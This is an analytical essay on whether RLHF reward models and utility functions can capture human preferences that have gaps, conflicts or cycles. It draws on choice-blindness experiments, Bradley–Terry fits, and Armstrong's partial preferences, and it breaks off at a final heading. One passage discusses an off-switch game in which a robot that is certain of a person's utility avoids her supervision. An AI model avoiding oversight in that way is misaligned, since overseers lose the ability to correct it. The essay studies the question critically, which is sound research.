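In 2005, the psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, and then secretly showed them the other face as if it were the one they had chosen. People noticed only 13% of these swaps, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tried the same trick on the kind of comparison used in RLHF. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the choices, they saw the chosen answer alone on a new page and were asked why it was better. Four of these times, each person instead saw the rejected answer, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of them objected to none.

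The other 91% are less alarming than they seem. Wu used language models to trace each explanation to one of the two answers and checked the results by hand. In 69 cases (34.5%), people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In 71 cases (35.5%), the reasons were too vague to trace. People defended the answer they had rejected in only 42 cases (21%). One of them had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, but she praised the swapped answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

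This experiment doesn't show that the original choices were unreliable. Participants may have forgotten which answer they picked or not bothered to object, and people can forget choices they made for good reasons. In ordinary annotation, nobody swaps the answers, and the label records the first choice. Better evidence for constructed preferences comes from earlier work that Wu cites, in which people whose choice of face had been swapped tended to favor the face they had been given instead when they chose again.

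Wu also tested how swapped labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from people, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained reward models of two sizes on the results. In the smaller model, the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped, compared with about 33% in the larger one. Yet the smaller model's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

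This follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose people pick the first goldfish poem 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1. If we swap a fraction s of the labels at random, the share that favors the first poem becomes 0.73(1 − s) + 0.27s. With 10% swapped, this share is 68%, and the score difference falls to about 0.8. With 30% swapped, it is 59%, and the difference falls to about 0.4. The first poem still scores higher until half the labels are swapped, so a developer who checks only accuracy will hardly notice that the differences have shrunk.

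Errors do more damage when they fall on close calls. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels where the scores were closest, the signal almost disappeared, whereas swapping the 30% where they were furthest apart left it largely intact. This is worrying because people in the kidney studies also changed their answers most on close calls. However, Wu reversed all the labels on the closest pairs. Someone who picked arbitrarily would match the original label about half the time, which should do less harm.

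Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, the labels carried no information, so the picks were no better than random. But that reward model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the selection was working.

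### Whether gaps explain the instability

People's answers change often enough that one forced choice is weak evidence of a settled preference, at least when the options are close. It is much harder to tell whether the changes come from gaps in people's preferences. Participants in the kidney studies and in Wu's experiment had to pick one of two options. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people could declare a tie but not say they were unable to decide. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did offer "can't tell" as an answer, but left those answers out of their analysis.

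Boerstler and colleagues found that people's choices were less stable when a Bradley–Terry model gave the two patients similar scores, and they suggest that some people may have been indifferent. But the model estimates its scores from people's choices. If someone can't rank two kinds of patient and picks arbitrarily, the model will also tend to give both kinds similar scores, so a forced choice makes a missing preference look like a near tie with some random error.

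An earlier kidney study, *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), asked participants 15 questions about pairs of patients. One group of 62 people could answer that a coin flip should decide, while another 60 people had to choose a patient. The first group asked for a coin flip in 275 of 930 answers (30%). This option clearly matters to people, and a forced choice doesn't show how often they would use it.

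Many people who would rather not decide still lean one way. Across the 15 questions, the more popular patient got 83% of the answers in the group that had to choose. In the group that could opt for a coin flip, that patient got 77% if we split the coin flips evenly and 89% if we ignore them. Both figures differ from 83% by a statistically significant amount. Assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the more popular patient when people had to choose. We would expect about 50% if those people had been indifferent.

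This doesn't prove their preferences had gaps. McElfresh and colleagues list several other reasons for indecision, such as finding both options bad or not wanting to "play god". A person could even clearly prefer one of two patients and still think a coin flip is the fairest way to decide.

A better test, which none of these studies tried, would combine repetition with the small improvement argument. Researchers could let people answer "I can't decide" separately from "their claims are equal", and then make one patient's prospects noticeably better. Anyone who still couldn't decide, and said so again a week later, would probably have a gap in their preferences.

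## What one utility function does to gaps and conflicts

Suppose that some of these changing answers do come from gaps in people's preferences. The case against fitting one utility function to them then goes like this:

1. People have gaps and conflicts in their preferences, including about choices that matter.
2. No utility function can represent a gap or a cycle.
3. A system that learns a utility function from forced choices will therefore end up with rankings that the person doesn't have.
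4. Acting on those rankings will serve the person badly.

Nobody disputes the mathematics in step 2, but it may not matter. Aumann's kind of utility function fills gaps arbitrarily but respects every real preference, so a system that maximizes it never picks an option when the person prefers another available one. If Sartre's student doesn't rank joining against staying, a system that puts joining slightly ahead does him no obvious wrong, since he has to do one or the other. On this view, filling gaps is harmless as long as the function gets his real preferences right and nobody mistakes the arbitrary rankings for preferences.

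### A worked example

Suppose we fit scores to the student's repeated choices between joining in a more useful post, joining in the original post, and staying with his mother. He picks the more useful post over the original one 95% of the time, and the other 5% are slips. He can't rank either post against staying, and when forced to choose, he picks staying half the time.

Suppose also that each pair comes up equally often. The Bradley–Terry scores with the lowest average penalty are those for which each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In a round of three comparisons, one for each pair, the more useful post wins 0.95 + 0.50 = 1.45 times on average. Staying wins 1.00 times and the original post 0.55 times. Only differences between scores matter, so we can give staying a score of 0. The other two totals lie equally far above and below 1.00, so the two posts have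 scores of x and −x. For the more useful post, we then need

1 / (1 + e^−2x) + 1 / (1 + e^−x) = 1.45

where the first term is its predicted chance of beating the original post and the second is its chance of beating staying. The solution is x ≈ 0.66, which gives the predictions in the third column.

| Choice | Student's picks | Fit with equal data | Fit with ten times as many comparisons of the two posts |
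|---|---|---|---|
| More useful post over original post | 95% | 79% | 92% |
| More useful post over staying | 50% | 66% | 78% |
| Staying over original post | 50% | 66% | 78% |

The fit weakens the one preference he has and adds two that he lacks. These scores would still be the best available with unlimited answers in the same proportions. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition in terms of log odds. The log odds for a pair of options are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of picking one and the chance of picking the other. Bradley–Terry scores can match a set of choices exactly only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of options. The student's log odds are 2.94 for the more useful post over the original one and zero for the other two pairs, so they add up to 2.94.

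The last column shows that the result also depends on which questions we ask. If we compare the two posts ten times as often, the scores reflect his real preference better, but the invented preferences get stronger too.

The fit can even reverse a majority. Suppose the student picks staying 51% of the time against each post. The scores still put the more useful post above staying, and predict that he will pick it 65% of the time. This happens because, with equal data, Bradley–Terry scores rank options by their total wins, and the more useful post wins easily against the original one. (In voting theory, this way of ranking is the Borda count, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes.)

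A system that picked the highest-scoring option would recommend that the student enlist if the more useful post were open, and stay at home if only the original post were. He might accept either recommendation. But if the system also used the scores to evaluate gambles, it would rate staying at home exactly as high as a coin toss between the two posts. If the odds of getting the more useful post were slightly better than even, it would recommend enlisting, based on answers he gave at random.

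### How forced choices make people look irrational

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a rational person can look irrational to a system that forces her to choose. In the paper's model, she has two utility functions, and two options are incomparable for her when the functions rank them differently. If she must choose, she weights one function by w and the other by 1 − w. She has no settled weight, so w varies around an average from one choice to the next.

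Suppose that, compared with staying, joining is 4 points better for the fight and 4 points worse for the student's mother. He then joins whenever the weight on the fight is above 1/2. If the more useful post adds a point for the fight, he chooses it over staying whenever that weight is above 4/9. If all weights are equally likely, he chooses the original post over staying 50% of the time and the more useful post over staying 56% of the time. But he always chooses the more useful post over the original one, because it is better for the fight and no worse for his mother. These choices resemble those in the worked example, although he has made no mistakes.

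A system that assumes a single utility function has to treat his reversals as errors. Benavoli and colleagues show that, when w stays fairly close to its average, the chance of picking x over y is approximately

Φ( (u(x) − u(y)) / (τ |d₁ − d₂|) )

where Φ is an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function, and u adds up the two utilities using the average weight. The numbers d₁ and d₂ are the amounts by which x beats y on each utility function, and τ measures how much the weight varies. The denominator acts as noise. It is 8τ when the student compares the original post with staying, but only τ when he compares the two posts.

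In a game that researchers use to study human oversight of AI, a robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to a person, who then allows the plan or switches the robot off. A robot that is certain of her utility function and expects her to make mistakes has no reason to defer. It will therefore avoid supervision by a rational person who looked error-prone only because she was forced to choose between options she couldn't compare. If she can instead report that options are incomparable, deferring to her is never worse than the robot's other options.

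Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the current alignment procedure is "flawed from the start", which is more than their proof supports. The robot is sure to avoid supervision only if it has no uncertainty about what the person wants, and they show that a robot that represents its uncertainty may still defer to someone who makes mistakes. The warning is relevant to reward models, which usually give a single estimate, but a chatbot doing an ordinary task, such as writing a poem, isn't deciding whether to let someone switch it off.

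### A hidden ranking with hard comparisons

People who think the student has a complete ranking can also use this formula. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes models in which a person has one utility function but finds some pairs harder to compare than others. The chance of picking x over y depends on the difference in utility divided by the difficulty of the comparison, which has the same form as Benavoli and colleagues' formula. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), the difficulty depends on how much the options' features differ. It is easy to see which of the two posts is better because they are alike in most respects, but joining and staying are harder to compare because they differ in almost everything.

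Suppose the student's utilities are 0.5 for the more useful post, 0 for staying and −0.5 for the original post. If the difficulty of comparing the two posts is 0.34 and the difficulty of comparing either one with staying is 10, the logistic formula predicts that he will pick the more useful post over the original one 95% of the time and over staying 51% of the time. This is almost the same pattern as in the worked example, although his preferences here have no gaps.

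A rate of exactly 50% in both comparisons with staying would rule out this explanation. These models predict 50% only when two options have equal utility, and staying can't be equal to both posts if one is better than the other. But it would take almost 10,000 answers to each question to reduce the margin of error to one percentage point. This is a good objection to step 1 of the argument, because choices alone may never show whether someone has a gap or a ranking that is very hard to apply.

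The standard Bradley–Terry model has no term for how hard two options are to compare. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that the model infers a small difference in reward both when the options are nearly equal and when a large difference between them is hard to see.

### Several priorities in one person

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models people who answer questions about how an automated system should make decisions, such as whom to save from a runaway trolley. Each person has several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and saving family members. Each priority has a weight and its own complete ranking of the rules the system could follow.

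For each question, the model separately adds up the weighted evidence for each of two answers. If both totals are low, the person is indifferent, as when a trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If both are high and similar, she is in conflict, as when she must choose between saving her mother and saving 1,000 strangers. She has a preference only when enough is at stake and one total clearly exceeds the other.

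Suppose the total is 0.50 for the mother and 0.45 for the strangers, and 0.06 for the sandwich and 0.01 for the bag. The difference is 0.05 in both cases. Bradley–Terry and similar models use only this difference, so they treat a terrible dilemma and a trivial choice as equally close to a tie.

Flanigan and Si's "indifference" includes more than exact ties, because the person would still have no preference if one sandwich were slightly nicer, as in a conflict. Testing whether a small improvement creates a preference therefore can't show whether someone is conflicted or doesn't care much. To tell the two apart, we need to know how strong the reasons on each side are.

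There is some evidence that people feel such conflicts. Flanigan and Si analyzed interviews from a kidney study in which 20 people each talked through three choices. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard, and eight did so in at least two of the three choices. But people can find a choice hard and still have a preference.

Comparisons can also miss a priority altogether. Suppose a system has to give out two equally useful goods, one at a time, to a woman's brother and a stranger. She mostly wants each of them to get one, but she also slightly favors her brother. When the system asks who should get the first good, she can't choose based on equality, because that depends on who gets the second. The same is true when it asks about the second good. Her answers therefore reflect only her slight preference for her brother, and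 the system learns to give him both goods. If equality has 90% of the weight and family 10%, this rule scores 0.10 on her priorities, compared with 0.95 for giving one good to each. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such comparisons could reveal how much weight she gives to equality.

Other priorities affect the answers in a misleading way. For example, someone who wants one person to get 55% of the benefit and another to get 45% may favor the first person in every separate question. A standard learner would then conclude that the first person should get everything. Such priorities can also produce cycles in a person's answers.

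These people may know exactly which overall distribution they want, so their preferences needn't have any gaps. A poor fit between someone's answers and a utility function therefore doesn't prove that her preferences are incomplete or inconsistent, because the questions may have been too narrow.

### Allowing ties

One obvious fix is to let people say that two options are tied. Statisticians have modeled ties since the 1960s, and the best-known models are Rao and Kupper's from 1967 and Davidson's from 1970. In Davidson's model, the probabilities of picking x, picking y and declaring a tie are proportional to e^u(x), e^u(y) and νe^((u(x) + u(y))/2), where ν controls how common ties are. If ν is 2, the probability of a tie is 50% when the scores are equal and 30% when they differ by 3.

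Such models do improve on the standard one when options are about equally good. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated videos, notes that the plain Bradley–Terry model often gives the two videos in a tied pair quite different scores, while a version with ties keeps the scores close. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) finds that ignoring ties also biases estimates of how strong people's preferences are, although it had no dataset with ties labelled by people.

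A tie is different from a gap, where someone can't decide between two options. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains that in both models, ties become more likely as the scores get closer. In Rao and Kupper's model, a judge can't separate two options whose scores differ by less than a threshold. Someone who answers "tie" because she can't decide will therefore seem to find the options nearly equal.

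If we ignore random errors, a threshold can explain why the student can't rank either of two posts against staying, by giving staying a score halfway between theirs. Now suppose he clearly prefers the second post to the first, and a third post to the second. The first and third posts must then be more than two thresholds apart, so staying can't be within one threshold of both. Under this model, he must have a preference between staying and at least one of those two posts, but he may be unable to rank staying against any of the three.

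### Cycles

Unlike a gap, a cycle always forces a utility function to contradict at least one of the person's preferences.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask when a reward model can represent a group's preferences. They require only that the model score one answer above another if a majority prefers it. Assuming no ties, this is possible if and only if the preferences contain no Condorcet cycle, in which a majority prefers each answer to the next and the last answer to the first. Without a cycle, some answer beats all the others, another beats all those that remain, and so on, so the model can assign scores in that order.

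A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if every member's preferences are consistent. Suppose one reader ranks three poems in the order 1, 2, 3, another ranks them 2, 3, 1, and a third ranks them 3, 1, 2. Two of the three readers prefer poem 1 to poem 2, two prefer poem 2 to poem 3, and two prefer poem 3 to poem 1. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three poems the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Since most reward models learn from many people's answers at once, a cycle in their data doesn't show that any one person has cyclic preferences.

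Liu and colleagues also prove that if at least three people rank a set of answers independently and at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of answers grows. This remains true if some answers are more popular than others, within fixed limits. With only three answers, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle. One cycle among thousands of answers is enough to rule out a perfect reward model, but it may do little harm in practice, because the answers in it can be so close in popularity that it hardly matters which one a chatbot gives.

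The proof assumes every individual has a strict ranking, so it covers conflicts between people but not gaps in one person's preferences. Liu and colleagues also set group ties aside, partly because they think a more precise comparison can always resolve them. Someone who thinks the student has no ranking to discover would deny that a more precise comparison could resolve his case.

Some newer models represent cycles directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each pair of answers by adding a cyclic part to the usual difference in rewards. In the simplest version, the model also places each answer on a circle, and the cyclic part is proportional to the sine of the angle from one answer to the other. If the shopper's three boxes of ornaments have equal rewards and are spaced evenly around the circle, each box is 120 degrees from the next. The sine of 120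 degrees is 0.87, so if the cyclic part equals the sine, the model predicts that she will pick each box over the next about 70% of the time.

This kind of model could also reproduce the student's choices exactly. It would give the more useful post a reward of 0.98, the original post −0.98 and staying 0, and add a cycle of strength 0.98. The cycle raises the log odds for the more useful post over the original from 1.96 to 2.94 and cancels the two invented preferences. But the student has no cyclic preferences. Like the Bradley–Terry model, this model also assumes an answer for every pair, so it still gives 50% for joining against staying, just as it would for a tie.

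### How much the errors cost

The remaining defence of a single utility function is that its errors rarely matter in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as a "local approximation" to a complex process, and recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and how systems trained with it behave. On this view, nobody should interpret the model's scores as a person's real utilities, so the fact that people don't have such utilities is not a serious objection.

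Scalar rewards do well by this standard. Huang, Li and colleagues tested their model on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must pick the best of several answers. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the plain Bradley–Terry version averaged 70.10% and the version with cycles averaged 70.95%. That gain is small, since removing a single design feature from the cyclic version changed its score by up to about one point. The gain was larger with a 2-billion-parameter base model, from 55.93% to 57.63%. However, the benchmark mostly tests areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, where some answers are simply better, so its scores are weak evidence about choices in which people's values conflict.

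There is also a theoretical reason to expect scalar rewards to work when cycles are weak. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) separates pairwise preferences into a part that a scalar reward can express and a remainder. It proves that when the remainder is small, two methods that use the full pairwise preferences give results close to those of ordinary RLHF. But the proof assumes a preference probability for every pair, so it doesn't cover gaps.

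Flanigan and Si used a simulation to estimate how much utility is lost by ignoring gaps. A standard learner had simulated people choose between candidates with five features, and used their choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature. A person who was conflicted or indifferent chose by one of three methods. The researchers then measured the utility lost when the learned rule chose among five candidates, as a share of what was at stake.

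| How the person chose when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important priority that gave a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses support the defence, at least for uses such as a poetry chatbot, where an occasional bad choice does little harm. The worst-case losses are more worrying for decisions such as who gets a kidney. An AI system that searches for high-scoring options may also encounter the bad cases more often than a random sample would suggest.

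These figures depend on how Flanigan and Si define a loss. They compare each choice with the one that has the highest weighted sum of the person's priorities, but they don't claim that she would prefer that choice. If she is torn between two candidates, the weighted sum is still higher for one of them or exactly equal for both. The simulation therefore counts picking the higher-scoring candidate as a success, even though she doesn't prefer that candidate.

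## Partial preferences as judgments inside a person's mental models

A system that fits a utility function to a person's choices has to infer from whole options what the person cared about in them. In 2019, Armstrong proposed partial preferences as the basic data of value learning. Each one is a judgment a person makes while thinking about only a few features of the world. For example, someone on her way home can think it would be better to run than to walk without having an opinion about how running compares with everything else she could do.

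### Three definitions

Armstrong (2019), in *Partial preferences and models*, describes a world by the values of many variables and divides these into two groups. The foreground variables are the ones the person is thinking about, such as how tired she is and whether she will be home in time to meet a friend. The background variables are everything else, including the GDP of Sweden and the distance of the Voyager 2 spacecraft from Earth. He then defines a partial preference as follows:

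1. Take two settings of the foreground variables, y+ (she runs) and y− (she walks).
2. Let z be any setting of the background variables within their normal range.
3. The partial preference is the judgment that, for every such z, the world made up of y+ and z is better than the world made up of y− and z.

Because the same z appears on both sides, the two worlds differ only in the foreground. The normal range matters because extreme backgrounds could change the judgment. If Voyager 2 were about to crash into her, its distance would affect how fast she ran. She doesn't need accurate beliefs about the background, though. She would get home the same way whether she thought malaria kills thousands of people or millions.

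The definition itself leaves some pairs of situations unranked. For example, it doesn't rank running home during an economic boom in Sweden against walking home during a Swedish recession, because the backgrounds differ.

Armstrong soon decided that the definition was too narrow, because it can't express "the more people smile, the better". If y+ is three people smiling and y− is two, the judgment covers only worlds with three smiles and worlds with two, so it doesn't include a preference for two smiles over one. We could add a separate partial preference for each pair of numbers, but that would turn one simple thought into a long list.

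Four months later, in *Toy model piece #1* (2019), he redefined a partial preference as a preorder. This is a relation, written ≤, that is transitive and under which every world is at least as good as itself. If w(n, v) is a world with n people smiling and background v, the preference about smiles becomes

w(n, v) ≤ w(m, v′) exactly when v = v′ and n ≤ m

For each background, this puts the worlds in a chain from fewest smiles to most. Worlds with different backgrounds aren't ranked against each other, since a preorder doesn't have to be complete.

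A preorder can also contain loops. Armstrong imagines someone who thinks Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. Transitivity then makes every city at least as good as every other, so the preorder ranks them all as equally good, which isn't what this person thinks. The shopper with three boxes of ornaments doesn't cause this problem, because her judgments about the red, green and blue balls are three separate partial preferences. None of them contains a loop, and they conflict only when someone combines them.

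By September, Armstrong thought preorders allowed too many kinds of structure. In *Toy model piece #4* (2019), a partial preference is a rule that turns each world in some set into a worse one, and never turns two worlds into the same one. For smiles, the rule is "the same world, but with one fewer person smiling", and applying it repeatedly produces the chain. A reader asked how such a rule could express "I prefer apples to both bananas and peaches", since it would have to turn one world into two. Armstrong replied that he would treat this as two preferences.

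The new definition also removes the need to separate foreground from background across all worlds at once. We can't combine every population size with every background, because a population of 10^20 makes sense for a civilization spread across the stars but not for a village. Removing one person, however, makes sense in both the civilization and the village.

All three definitions leave many comparisons open. A reader of *Toy model piece #1* considered the judgments that more social connection is better when everyone's basic needs are met and that a good safety net is better when one is extremely poor. Neither implies that having one's needs met is better than being poor. Armstrong answered that a third partial preference has to supply that comparison.

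### Weights and one-step hypotheticals

In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong represents the direction and strength of a judgment by a number J(A, B), which is positive if the person judges situation A better than B and negative if she judges it worse. Swapping the situations changes the sign, so J(B, A) = −J(A, B). The size of the number is the judgment's weight, which he admits is hard to define. For most pairs, J has no value because the person has never compared them. A missing judgment can therefore be distinguished from a tie, unlike in the Bradley–Terry model.

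People make very few of these judgments at any one moment. Someone explaining an idea isn't thinking about her taste in music, although she could describe it at once if asked. Armstrong therefore includes the judgments a person would make after a short prompt, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television. He calls these prompts one-step hypotheticals. Some raise questions the person has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe today.

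The prompt has to be brief and the first in some period, such as a week. These limits exist because questions can change people's values, and a system that could ask unlimited questions might steer a person towards values that were easy to satisfy. Nobody could try every possible first question on a real person, so the system would have to estimate her responses.

One reader asked whether such prompts reveal hidden preferences or force people to make up new ones. Armstrong expects "a bit of both". He thinks the answers will sometimes contradict each other, especially on unfamiliar questions, but that the pattern of contradictions is also informative.

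In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019), Armstrong estimates that one or two questions about a violin would be enough to change a person's attitude to it and taint her later answers. A reader wondered whether the earlier answers might be the tainted ones. Keswani and colleagues faced a similar question in their kidney study and couldn't answer it from choices alone. Armstrong settles the question by choosing to favor early answers. This protects people from manipulation, but it may give a snap judgment priority over a considered one.

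### Simple and composite preferences

Some prompts set off a long chain of reasoning. Armstrong's example is the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, which threatened a relic said to be part of the True Cross. Suppose ten firefighters could save it, with a 10% chance that all ten would die. He first notes that the relic is probably an important medieval object even if it isn't from the True Cross, and that millions of people would value it in the future. He then treats the risk as roughly equivalent to one certain death, considers that firefighters accept danger but are probably young, and decides that saving the relic isn't worth the risk.

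He calls this answer a composite of many partial preferences. Only simple judgments count as basic data, such as "no mere object is worth a human life", which needs only one mental model and one comparison.

By this standard, much of the data that developers use to train reward models is composite. So is the data from the kidney studies, which recorded each person's choice of patient but not the judgments that led to it. Even when someone can't decide, as with Sartre's student, the individual judgments may be clear.

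### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about what they want, such as "I want to be more generous" and "I would like to be free of bias". Armstrong calls these meta-preferences. A smoker who wishes she didn't want a cigarette has one too. Armstrong would keep both her desire and her wish as data, and use the wish to lower the weight of the desire.

A meta-preference doesn't automatically override other preferences. Armstrong thinks, for example, that a vague wish to meet some formal standard of behavior needn't outweigh a strong love for a particular person. This seems sensible, but it makes a lot depend on how the preferences are weighted. To tell whether the smoker's wish to quit outweighs her craving, someone has to decide how to compare the strength of two such different attitudes.

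Other meta-preferences refer to themselves. "Simple meta-preferences should count for less" is a simple meta-preference, so it reduces its own weight. Armstrong avoids most such problems by arranging meta-preferences in levels and letting each one affect only those below it, but he has no general solution for those that don't fit into levels. A more practical difficulty is that people tend to reject values that others impose on them. If an AI system told someone what she really wanted, she might well disagree, whatever it had said.

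### Why behavior is not enough

Armstrong argues against relying on behavior to learn preferences, even though watching what people do would be much easier than finding judgments in their minds. His main argument is a result about inverse reinforcement learning from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches a person act and infers her reward function, a utility function that scores each action in each situation.

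To infer what someone wants from what she does, we need to know how she turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this her planner. It is a function p that takes a reward function R and produces a policy, which specifies what she does in every situation. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function together explain her behavior if p(R) = π, where π is her actual policy.

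The first result is that any reward function can explain any policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is. So a woman who runs home may want to be on time, to be late, or nothing at all. Observing her further can't help, because the result holds even if we know what she would do in every situation.

The usual remedy in machine learning is to favor simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

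- She wants nothing, and her planner produces π regardless.
- She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and her reward function gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.
- She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and her reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.

We can work out π from any explanation of her behavior by applying the planner to the reward function, so no explanation can be much simpler than π itself. But each absurd explanation takes only a few extra instructions to build from π, so each is about as simple as an explanation can be.

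A second argument takes a sensible explanation, a planner p and a reward R with p(R) = π, and reverses both. The planner −p, defined by −p(R) = p(−R), treats every reward as a penalty. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair explains the same behavior, and its description is only slightly longer or shorter. We therefore can't reliably use simplicity to decide whether the woman who runs home is competently trying to be on time or incompetently trying to be late.

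### What the result assumes and leaves open

The most important premise is that we know nothing about how rational the person is. Another is that we measure simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Without this restriction, someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest program. What makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

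The sign argument is also weaker than it may seem. Under the standard way of favoring simplicity, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit difference would make the shorter explanation about 1,000 times as probable as its reverse. But the difference might not favor the sensible explanation, and it could change with the programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, though the sign argument doesn't depend on this. They argue that a sensible explanation would have to specify the exact size of every bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine, and a full description of a person would have to account for this difference. People also disagree about which behavior is rational.

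The result leaves open how much we need to assume before we can infer preferences from behavior. People infer each other's wants all the time, and often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about wants and rationality that they couldn't have learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few would be enough.

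Later research has mostly added assumptions about the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that we can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching her in two environments that respond differently enough to her actions. This requires knowing how she turns rewards into actions. The paper also notes that we can always fit her behavior perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it, which is much like the second absurd explanation.

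Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume that the person gets better with practice, not that she already acts well. They prove guarantees for some ways of learning her reward function and show that no guarantees are possible for others. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes a more empirical approach, training a model to infer rewards from behavior collected on tasks where the rewards are already known. We then have to assume that people turn rewards into actions in much the same way on new tasks.

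These methods are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, since each adds information that behavior alone doesn't provide. But they are all designed to find a single reward function, which is also Armstrong and Mindermann's goal. If a person's preferences have gaps, knowing her planner won't fill them.

### What looking inside adds

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show why knowing a person's thinking might help in learning their preferences. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. She can fold, or she can call by matching his bet, in which case the better hand wins. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice calls.

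Alice may call because she wants Bob's money and has worked out from the cards that he probably can't beat her. Or she may call because she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, having taken his confidence as a sign that he has the two cards and she will lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same action. If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, or from Bob's manner and calls when they are below 50%.

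Reading the procedure helps only if we know what its parts mean. A variable named "chance of winning" is easy to interpret in a program, but the parts of a brain have no names. Armstrong later pointed out that even complete knowledge of an algorithm leaves several ways to label its parts. One person might label a component "beliefs" and another "preferences". Choosing between these labels requires further assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that shouting and a red face are signs of anger.

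Looking inside the mind still requires assumptions. Armstrong calls his own definition of partial preferences a normative assumption, because nothing forces us to treat judgments in mental models as a person's preferences. Its advantage is that it is plausible and rules out absurd explanations, such as that a woman who thinks "I'd better run or I'll be late" is trying to be late.

### Extending a judgment to unfamiliar cases

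Armstrong's plan was to group similar partial preferences and extend each group to all possible worlds, which he thought standard machine learning could do. The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that he values positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to extend this judgment, because he can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having such an experience. He suggested that people extend such concepts by doing philosophy, and that an AI system might have to learn to do the same.

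Armstrong agreed that machine learning wasn't ready for this. He thought the difficulty lay in an earlier step, symbol grounding, which means working out what the concepts in a person's mind refer to. His approach relies on the other ideas that normally accompany a concept. For example, people who want "natural" products often assume they are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas are easier to apply than "natural" in an unfamiliar world.

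That works if someone uses "natural" as shorthand for things she cares about more. Consciousness is harder because Wei Dai doesn't value it as shorthand for something else, and the things that normally accompany it, such as a living brain, may be missing in the cases that puzzle him.

Armstrong later worked on this problem under the name of concept extrapolation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he compares it to how physics changed when experiments showed that the speed of light is the same however fast the observer moves. He thinks there was only one way to adapt the Newtonian concepts, but that other concepts can have several legitimate successors. If "conscious experience" has several successors, a person's judgment that it is good doesn't cover the cases where they differ, and a system that picks one successor is deciding those cases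 for her.

In another interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong calls such gaps the hardest part of the problem. His example is an elected leader who starts to act like a dictator. People have views about resisting tyrants and about accepting election results, but this case partly fits both, and they may have no partial preference about it. He advises avoiding futures so strange that our moral categories break down, which limits the damage from gaps but doesn't show how to fill them.

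### Whether there are preferences to find

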